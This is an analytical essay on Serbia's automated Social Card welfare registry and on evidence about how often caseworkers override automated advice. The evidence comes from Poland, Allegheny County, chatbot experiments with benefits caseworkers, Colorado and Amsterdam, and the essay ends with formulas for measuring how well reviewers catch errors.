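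Social workers told Amnesty's researchers that they often deferred to the registry even after establishing that the data were incorrect. Amnesty attributes the deference partly to automation bias, but that seems to be the wrong explanation in these cases, because the social workers didn't trust the data they acted on. The training Amnesty recommends might help a social worker who never thought to doubt an entry, but those who knew an entry was wrong needed written permission to disregard it and some protection if they did.

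### How far the testimony goes

Amnesty International interviewed 21 recipients, reviewed the files of five people who had appealed, and spoke to four social workers, eight government officials and eight representatives of civil society groups. It also read the law, the tender documents and the ministry's training materials. The ministry refused to release the software's full documentation, citing intellectual property. Much of the account of how the registry works therefore comes from people who used it or lost money because of it.

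The sample cannot show how often the registry's data are wrong, because Amnesty was looking for people who had lost assistance. Legal-aid groups were involved in several of their appeals, which suggests that these groups helped Amnesty find them, and such groups mostly see cases in which something has gone wrong. Fifteen of the 21 people in the sample were Roma, so the interviews are a good source on the problems Roma recipients face but a poor basis for comparing them with other recipients.

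Some details are also inconsistent. Amnesty writes that all 21 had lost support, yet at least three of the people it quotes describe payments they were still receiving, perhaps because they had got them back. In one chapter, a father called Brane appeals and loses because of a car he can neither use nor sell. In another, he misses the deadline while proving that a bank balance of 100,000 dinars was the tax office's mistake. Both could be true if the centre gave two reasons, but Amnesty does not make this clear.

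There is even less evidence about social workers. Four interviews and recipients' memories of conversations at the centre cannot establish how most of the 1,400 officials with access to the registry behaved. But other sources describe similar problems. A 11 held its own discussions with social workers in 2023 and 2024. The European Commission wrote in its 2024 report on Serbia that the registry's automatic processing left social workers too little room to make an assessment before the decision. A Context reporter met Jovana Andjela, a single mother in Belgrade whose benefits stopped in 2022 (*As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out*).

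Some social workers in A 11's discussion group in September 2024 said the registry had made their work easier because they no longer had to gather documents.

### The ministry's answer

The ministry maintains that the registry only supplies facts from official records and that social workers make the decisions, which it calls their "autonomous responsibility". It told Amnesty International that social workers did not need to know how the system worked to do their job, and that automatic document collection had given them more time to meet recipients. The social workers and recipients whom Amnesty interviewed said otherwise.

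The ministry acknowledged that the source databases could contain errors, but said that it had recorded none since the registry began and that the income data were "100% accurate". The case of D. B. and the 21 tonnes of cardboard is hard to reconcile with that claim. An agency that believes its data cannot be wrong has no obvious reason to tell staff how to handle errors.

Its best evidence that the registry helps people is that, in the first year, the system indicated in 106,838 cases that an existing recipient could claim something more, such as child benefit or free childcare. That is roughly one case for every two people then receiving financial social assistance, although the cases may include recipients of other benefits. Some of these people would probably never have known what they were entitled to, and a caseworker with hundreds of files and no registry could easily have missed it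 too.

The ministry counted notices, however, and did not say how many led to a payment, how many warned that someone might no longer be eligible, or how many of those warnings ended in termination. Without these figures we can't tell whether the registry led to more benefits being granted than withdrawn. The registry also did nothing for poor people who were not yet in the system, whom the World Bank had hoped it would help to reach.

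### Does a human decide?

Serbia's 2018 data protection law closely follows the GDPR, and its Article 38 restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, much as the GDPR's Article 22 does. A decision that takes away the money a family needs for food clearly meets that standard. The ministry's position implies that the article does not apply, because a social worker makes the decision.

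The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment concerned a German credit agency that had used much the same defence. SCHUFA had given a bank a score estimating how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that its customers made the actual decisions. On 7 December 2023, three days after Amnesty published its findings, the court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the agency's customer "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not be required to.

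Serbian recipients faced a similar gap. Bogdan's centre could not explain the bank account, and the ministry said decisions were up to the centre. But Serbia is not in the EU, so its courts do not have to follow the ruling, though they may find it persuasive because the two laws are so alike.

It is also uncertain whether the ruling covers a registry like this one. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, while the registry mostly passes on records. If a decision counted as automated whenever an official record settled it, refusing to let someone board a plane with an expired passport would count too. The ruling more plausibly covers the notification than the data behind it. By the time a case turns red, software has compared the records with the eligibility rules and found a conflict, which is a large part of deciding a claim.

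Whether social workers draw strongly on the notifications is a question of fact. In the German case, the lower court found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The equivalent figure for Serbia would be the share of red notifications about eligibility that ended in a loss of assistance. The ministry could presumably calculate this share but has not published it.

Under the EU's 2018 guidelines, a social worker's involvement counts as real review only if the worker has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Whether that standard was met could vary from case to case. The centre that read Dinko's documents and restored his family's payments seems to have carried out a real review, though a late one. The centre that wrote down Petar's explanation and then relied only on the registry looks much more like it carried out a nominal review.

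Even a fully automated decision can be lawful if a statute authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. The government could argue that the Social Card Law is such a statute, but it would have difficulty showing that the safeguards are suitable, because people often could not comment on the data before losing their assistance. Trifković and colleagues also argue that the Social Card Law conflicts with the data protection law in other ways, including its principle that an authority should collect only the data it needs. Serbia's data protection commissioner raised a similar concern and told Amnesty that nobody had explained why the registry needed so much data. The ministry's assessment rated the risk to personal data as "low and very low".

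A 11 asked Serbia's Constitutional Court to review the law in April 2022. Amnesty and seven other organisations supported the request with a legal opinion. According to ESCR-Net's *Serbia challenges discriminatory government algorithms in court*, the opinion argued that the automation appeared designed to exclude existing recipients. That is difficult to prove without seeing the software, and A 11 has been trying to obtain the source code since 2022. The information commissioner twice overturned the ministry's refusal, and the ministry refused again. A 11 appealed a third time, had no answer after almost a year, and went to court in March 2025. The Constitutional Court had still not ruled on the law by 3 June 2026, according to A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out of the social protection* (2026).

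The State Audit Institution examined the system in 2024, but mainly as information technology. It found that the ministry had spent about 657 million dinars on the system, had not finished putting it into operation and had no plan for keeping it running in an emergency. It also found that the ministry had not properly limited its maintenance contractor's access, which potentially let the contractor see recipients' personal data without permission.

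### How many people lost assistance

A 11 gets the recipient counts from the ministry through freedom-of-information requests. The last column is the change from the previous count.

| Date | People receiving financial social assistance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | 211,266 | – |
| 1 January 2023 | 182,773 | −28,493 |
| 31 December 2023 | 167,160 | −15,613 |
| 1 March 2025 | 152,982 | −14,178 |
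| 1 March 2026 | 150,226 | −2,756 |

The total fall is 61,040, or 29 percent. A 11 Initiative writes that more than 60,000 people lost their right to assistance under the Social Card Law, which seems to be the same number. Its earlier statement, *Two years of the Social Card Law*, gave at least 44,000, which matches the fall up to the end of 2023.

New recipients offset some of the people who left, so more than 61,000 people may have lost their payments at some point, including some who later got them back. But many will have left because they found work, moved away or died. A newspaper article that Amnesty cites reported that people had collected benefits in the names of 1,134 dead recipients. Ending those payments harmed nobody who was entitled to them.

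The number had also fallen before the registry existed, from 268,000 people in 2018 to about 210,000 in 2020. But it then hardly changed until early 2022, so the fall after that was not simply the same trend continuing.

The timing is weaker evidence for A 11's case than it seems. Nearly half of the fall in recipients came before January 2023, but according to a talk published by the Council of Europe, the registry began in several larger municipalities and reached the rest of the country only by September 2023. Either the first municipalities lost a great many recipients, or something else was also reducing the numbers. The ministry attributes the fall to better living standards. Amnesty replies that the absolute poverty rate stayed at about 7 percent. This is a good objection, but the income limit for assistance is even lower than the poverty line, and the number of people below that limit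 could have changed.

The national totals can't show how much of the fall the registry caused. It probably caused a substantial part, given the sudden losses in places like Kraljevo, but any exact figure would be a guess. Wu and Meyer used Indiana's partial rollout to separate the effect of the IBM system from that of the recession. Serbia also introduced its registry gradually, so a similar comparison would be possible with monthly figures for each municipality and the date each one began using the registry.

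### Appeals

People who lose assistance have 15 days to appeal. If they miss the deadline, they must wait three months before applying again. A 11 Initiative reports 1,818 appeals between the registry's introduction and 2026, or about 3 for every 100 of the 60,000 people it says lost their payments.

The real share of decisions appealed is probably higher, because one decision usually covers a whole household. If we assume, for illustration, an average household of two and a half people, 61,000 people would correspond to about 24,000 decisions, and 1,818 appeals would be over 7 percent of them. That is still a low rate for a benefit that people needed for food.

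Not everyone who didn't appeal had accepted the decision. Some people told Amnesty International that the centre had informed them by telephone, without giving them a written decision or mentioning a right to appeal. Social workers advised others to wait three months and reapply because an appeal would take longer. D. B. dropped his plan to appeal over the cardboard after his centre offered him a one-off payment if he did not file.

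Some centres also refused to accept a new application while an appeal was pending, particularly after terminations under the Social Card Law. People had to choose between contesting the old decision and seeking money for the coming months, and many withdrew their appeals. The ministry confirmed in March 2023 that the practice had no legal basis, but Trifković and colleagues saw it continue throughout that year. They recorded no cases in 2024, but none of the people they helped had tried to reapply during an appeal.

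Neither A 11 nor Amnesty gives an overall success rate for appeals. Mirjana won with legal help, as did Vanja, an older woman who had been without assistance for at least six months. A high success rate would be evidence that many terminations were wrong, though it would be weak evidence about the people who never appealed. The outcomes of all 1,818 appeals, with the reasons, would be one of the most useful things the ministry could publish.

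### Earnings that nobody earned

Social workers sometimes used their judgement against recipients. Serbian rules let a centre estimate what someone who is able to work could have earned and count that amount as income. A 11 saw centres attribute unrealistic earnings to people as early as 2019, before the registry existed. The practice eased in 2022 and 2023, while the centres were adopting the registry, but in 2024 it became one of the main obstacles to getting assistance. Some of the later fall in recipient numbers may therefore have little to do with the registry's data.

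Trifković and colleagues describe two couples whose applications the centres repeatedly rejected. In one couple, Nada has eight children. In the other, Tihana cannot work, and her husband is also in poor health. Each time, the centre was assessing the same man for the same period.

| Decision | Work the centre thought he could find | Monthly earnings attributed (dinars) |
|---|---|---|
| Nada's husband, first | 7 days | 22,400 |
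| Nada's husband, second | 10 days | 32,000 |
| Tihana's husband, first | 15 days of 8 hours | 36,000 |
| Tihana's husband, second | 12 days of 4 hours | 14,400 |
| Tihana's husband, third | 11 days of 8 hours | 26,400 |

The rate of pay, which works out at 3,200 dinars a day for Nada's husband and 300 dinars an hour for Tihana's, never changed. Only the amount of work changed, and the centre had to judge that itself. Nada's husband had in fact been looking after their other children while she was on bed rest during a high-risk pregnancy. The increase from seven days to ten came after she won an appeal.

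Appeals against attributed earnings usually succeed, according to Trifković and colleagues. But the appeal body almost never decides the claim itself. It cancels the decision and sends the case back to the same centre, which can attribute a new amount. Each stage tends to take at least two months, so a family can keep winning appeals for more than a year without receiving anything.

In some cases, centres used one method after the other. A centre first reduced a family's assistance because the registry showed income from seasonal work, which by law should not have counted. Until June 2023, the ministry's form wrongly required centres to include that income, so a social worker who followed it would have made the same mistake even without the registry. The family appealed and got the case sent back. The centre then reduced the assistance again, this time because of seasonal earnings the family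 had supposedly missed out on.

The same form had a separate section for missed earnings. Social workers who filled it in were following an official procedure, but if they disregarded an entry in the registry, they had to justify it to a ministry that could monitor them. That may be why the centres' remaining discretion so often worked against the applicant.

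## How often caseworkers overrule automated advice when someone counts

Override rates for Indiana, Arkansas, Rotterdam and Serbia do not seem to be public. Figures exist for a few other services, and some researchers have run experiments in which they knew which computer advice was wrong. The share of results that caseworkers changed ranges from under 1 percent to more than 40 percent, but a higher rate is not always better.

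### Polish job centres

The Polish software sorted job seekers into three categories, or profiles, based on the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from the job centre's records, such as age, education and time out of work, and an adviser filled in the rest by interviewing the job seeker. The software then scored the answers and assigned a profile, which the adviser could see and change.

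The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 33 percent of people received the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes. Job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for this group, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that advisers changed 0.58 percent of profiles. They took the figure from a 2015 labour ministry document, so it covers only the system's early period. The ministry also found that 49.3 percent of advisers had changed at least one profile. Job centres had an average of 234 unemployed people per adviser in 2014, so 0.58 percent means one or two changes across an adviser's caseload.

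Advisers had to type in a justification to change a profile. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect them all. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, and 69 percent of those in 2015 took no more than four minutes. Even a brief written justification would have made them considerably longer.

But the ministry's figure leaves out much of what advisers decided. The ministry advised them not to show interviewees the form or its list of possible answers, so they had to translate what people told them into one of the options. The 22 possible answers to a question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One adviser said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only real problem was the lack of an address. Such choices could affect the profile, but they did not count as overrides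 because advisers made them before the computer produced a result.

Advisers did not always use this freedom to help people, so more overrides would not necessarily have meant more help for the unemployed. Some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. The ministry's training materials also told advisers they could change a profile if someone's attitude did not seem to match their answers.

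The low rate is also poor evidence that advisers trusted the software. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job-centre staff said profiling was useless in their daily work. Some staff treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the person. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled the law behind the system unconstitutional in 2018, and the government abandoned profiling the following year.

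### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their system far more often. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated likelihood that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, although a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

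Some of the scores were wrong, mostly because faulty database queries returned zeros for information the county had. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the model was introduced. The study left out reports that the county had to investigate by law, such as those alleging sexual abuse, because workers had no choice about them.

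| Reports | Investigated | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| All in the analysis | About 45% | About 55% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% | 34% |
| Labelled mandatory, though the correct score was too low for the label | 57% | 43% |

Workers were more likely to reject the label when it was wrong, even though they apparently didn't know about the fault. They knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history.

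They were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. They appear to have chosen well, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15 percent of the other families investigated in that range.

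Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. For a system like Rotterdam's, this is the more important weakness, because a score that is too high can lead to a pointless investigation.

The figures in the table show that workers could partly distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, but not how often their final decisions were right. The 43 percent isn't the share of errors that workers caught, because some of the reports with a wrong label probably deserved an investigation anyway. A child may need help even if the model's correct score is below 18.

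De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced a score. New staff who have always had a score may be less used to reading the records themselves. The screen also didn't explain the score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records.

Caseworkers may also override a system more readily for some people than for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more often when it fits a stereotype. The research on American judges that Green cites found such a pattern, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign of one in Allegheny County. Once workers there had the model, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase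 for white children. Their decisions on these reports also did not vary with the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can also plant errors instead of waiting for a software fault. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people claim food stamps and other benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and set the share that were right, from 53 percent for some caseworkers to 100 percent for others.

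Caseworkers who saw the suggestions answered 70 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 49 percent in the control group. The next table gives the share of correct answers for the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
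| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy the most on easy questions. Three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers got these right, so many of those who followed a wrong suggestion would probably have done better on their own, which fits the definition of automation bias well.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when the chatbot suggested the correct answer to every hard question, they got only 65 percent of them right. They reported following about 70 percent of the chatbot's suggestions, and this share did not change significantly with its quality. Their impressions of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

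Caseworkers in this experiment accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones, although their override rate of about 30 percent would look like evidence of careful review in an agency's annual report.

The conditions were in some ways harder than in a real office. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use search engines or other tools, and only about half of the questions resembled their usual work. The caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, and 37 percent failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. Allegheny's call workers, who did better at spotting errors, could check the score against the records and the caller's account. This access to evidence plausibly explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it because the two groups were doing different jobs.

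Training may help people avoid automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public and concludes that the military group was less susceptible. It adds that reducing people's excessive trust in a system doesn't automatically reduce their unjustified distrust of it, so an agency would need to test for both.

Caseworkers can also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a report on the same chatbot experiment and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, notes that use tended to decline. A log of overrides would not include caseworkers who never open the chatbot, even though they are ignoring its advice.

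*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, with eight Colorado officials who do decide unemployment claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, these officials send follow-up questions. The researchers' tool drafted the questions, which the officials could edit, delete or add to.

The researchers assigned each of 200 past claims to four officials, two with the tool and two without it. Members of the state's quality-assurance team then compared the questionnaires without knowing which had been written with the tool. They found no clear difference in quality, and the tool saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily have been chance. Yet all eight officials called the tool useful and said it was important to edit its drafts. Their opinion of the tool and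 their willingness to correct it didn't show whether their work had improved.

In 54 percent of comparisons, the quality team preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions officials had originally sent, and in 31 percent it preferred the original questions. The control group's questionnaires, which officials wrote during the trial without the tool, also beat the originals, by 56 percent to 26. The officials may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew they were part of a trial. Without the control group, the state could easily have taken the first result as proof that the tool worked.

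### Amsterdam tests its own caseworkers

While developing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, Amsterdam measured how caseworkers made that selection on their own. This baseline also helps in judging how well caseworkers correct a computer's choices.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to replace the caseworker's first review, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, excluding gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application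 with a risk score above 0.56.

The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group:

wrongly flagged share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

Amsterdam applied the same test to its caseworkers. The table combines results from the Pulitzer Center's article and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

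| Who or what selected the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested on past applications | Men and people without Dutch nationality |
| Adjusted model, tested on past applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Adjusted model, live pilot in 2023 | Women and Dutch nationals |

The city had adjusted the model by changing how much each past case counted in its training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, for example, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. This removed most of the difference by nationality in the test. But the city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, which wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people.

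The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal of the bias. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

The two accounts, both from the same joint investigation, differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center writes that a human would review each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Dutch Algorithm Register mentions an enforcement employee who checked the model's result, which may be the human review Pulitzer Center meant. If so, the evidence on caseworkers' bias comes from the earlier tests, and nobody measured how often a caseworker would have disagreed with the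 model on a live application.

The result also depends on the definition of fairness. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, so by the city's definition it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 percent of the Dutch, so by that measure its flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants. An agency that compares overrides between groups would also have to choose between these measures.

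Amsterdam's figures also depend on investigators' opinions about which applications deserved a closer look, and the city acknowledged that these opinions were partly subjective. Still, few governments have tested their own caseworkers in this way. When the pilot ended, the city went back to the process it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare decisions.

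### Why an override rate is not enough

If a system is right in 98 of every 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would override the other two. An agency that reports a 2 percent override rate may therefore have excellent reviewers, but reviewers who overrode 2 percent of cases at random would produce the same rate.

The next table shows what four imaginary reviewers would do with 10,000 such cases, 200 of which the system got wrong. Each case has only two possible outcomes, such as approval or refusal, so overriding a correct result always creates an error.

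| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides too readily | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 900 |

The first two reviewers override the system equally often, but one removes every error and the other nearly doubles the number of errors. The fourth reviewer overrides it most often and catches three-quarters of its errors, yet leaves the most errors overall.

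The relationship can be written as:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the system's results that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct results that reviewers wrongly change. A count of overrides gives only the left-hand side, which many combinations of e, c and f can produce.

The Polish advisers changed 0.58 percent of profiles, so even if every change was an improvement, they can't have corrected more than that share of profiles. That would be at most 58 percent of the errors if one profile in 100 was wrong, and less than 6 percent if one in ten was. Nobody seems to have established how many profiles were wrong, which would be difficult because "employment potential" is partly a matter of opinion.

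Whether an override rate is too low can depend heavily on the system's error rate. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of food-stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect. If a computer's recommended refusals were wrong that often, a perfect reviewer would overturn 44 of every 100, and an override rate of 2 percent would leave at least 42 incorrect refusals in place.

### Finding the errors that reviewers miss

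An agency could measure c by adding 50 files with known mistakes to its reviewers' normal work, while making sure that none of the resulting decisions reached a real applicant. If the reviewers caught 30, the estimate would be 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Fifty ordinary files from a system that is right 98 percent of the time would contain only one error on average, too few to learn from. The agency would also need test files in which the system was right, to find out how often reviewers overturn a correct result.

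The planted errors should resemble those that actually occur. A missing payslip, which tests whether reviewers would contact the applicant, is much closer to what went wrong in Indiana than a wrong sum, which tests whether they check the arithmetic. Reviewers may take more care if they know a test is under way, so it is better to spread the files over several months.

An agency can also test reviewers without planting errors. When it discovers a fault later, it can check what reviewers did with the past results that were wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County.

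An agency should also have someone redecide a random sample of completed cases without seeing the computer's result or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, because that is where the missed errors are. A check that covers only potential refusals, like Indiana's second review of disability assessments, can't find people whom the agency wrongly approved. Federal and state teams already audit a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues. But an auditor who reads only the original file won't find information that was never in it, so some checks should include a call to the applicant.

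If reviewers recorded a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's, as Green suggests, the records would also show how often they disagreed with the system and then adopted its decision. The log should include whether each override helped or harmed the applicant, since the Polish override rate combined both.

Appeals are another source of evidence, but the usual figure, the share that succeed, covers only people who appealed. Suppose an agency ends 1,000 people's benefits, 30 of them appeal and 15 win. Half of the appeals succeeded, but they reversed only 1.5 percent of the agency's decisions. If the appeal body was always right, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.5 percent, if the agency was right about everyone who didn't appeal, to 98.5 percent, if it was wrong about all of them. In Serbia, A 11's figures imply about three appeals for every 100 people who lost assistance,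 so even a complete list of outcomes would leave a similarly wide range.

To narrow it, the agency has to look at people who did not appeal:

error rate = a × w + (1 − a) × q

In this formula, a is the share of people who appeal, w is the share of appeals that succeed, and q is the share of wrong decisions among people who did not appeal. Suppose the agency re-examines the cases of a random 100 of the 970 people who did not appeal and finds that 12 should have kept their benefits. Its estimated error rate is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.12, or about 13 percent. That is far below the 50 percent success rate on appeal, but almost nine times the 1.5 percent of decisions that the agency reversed.
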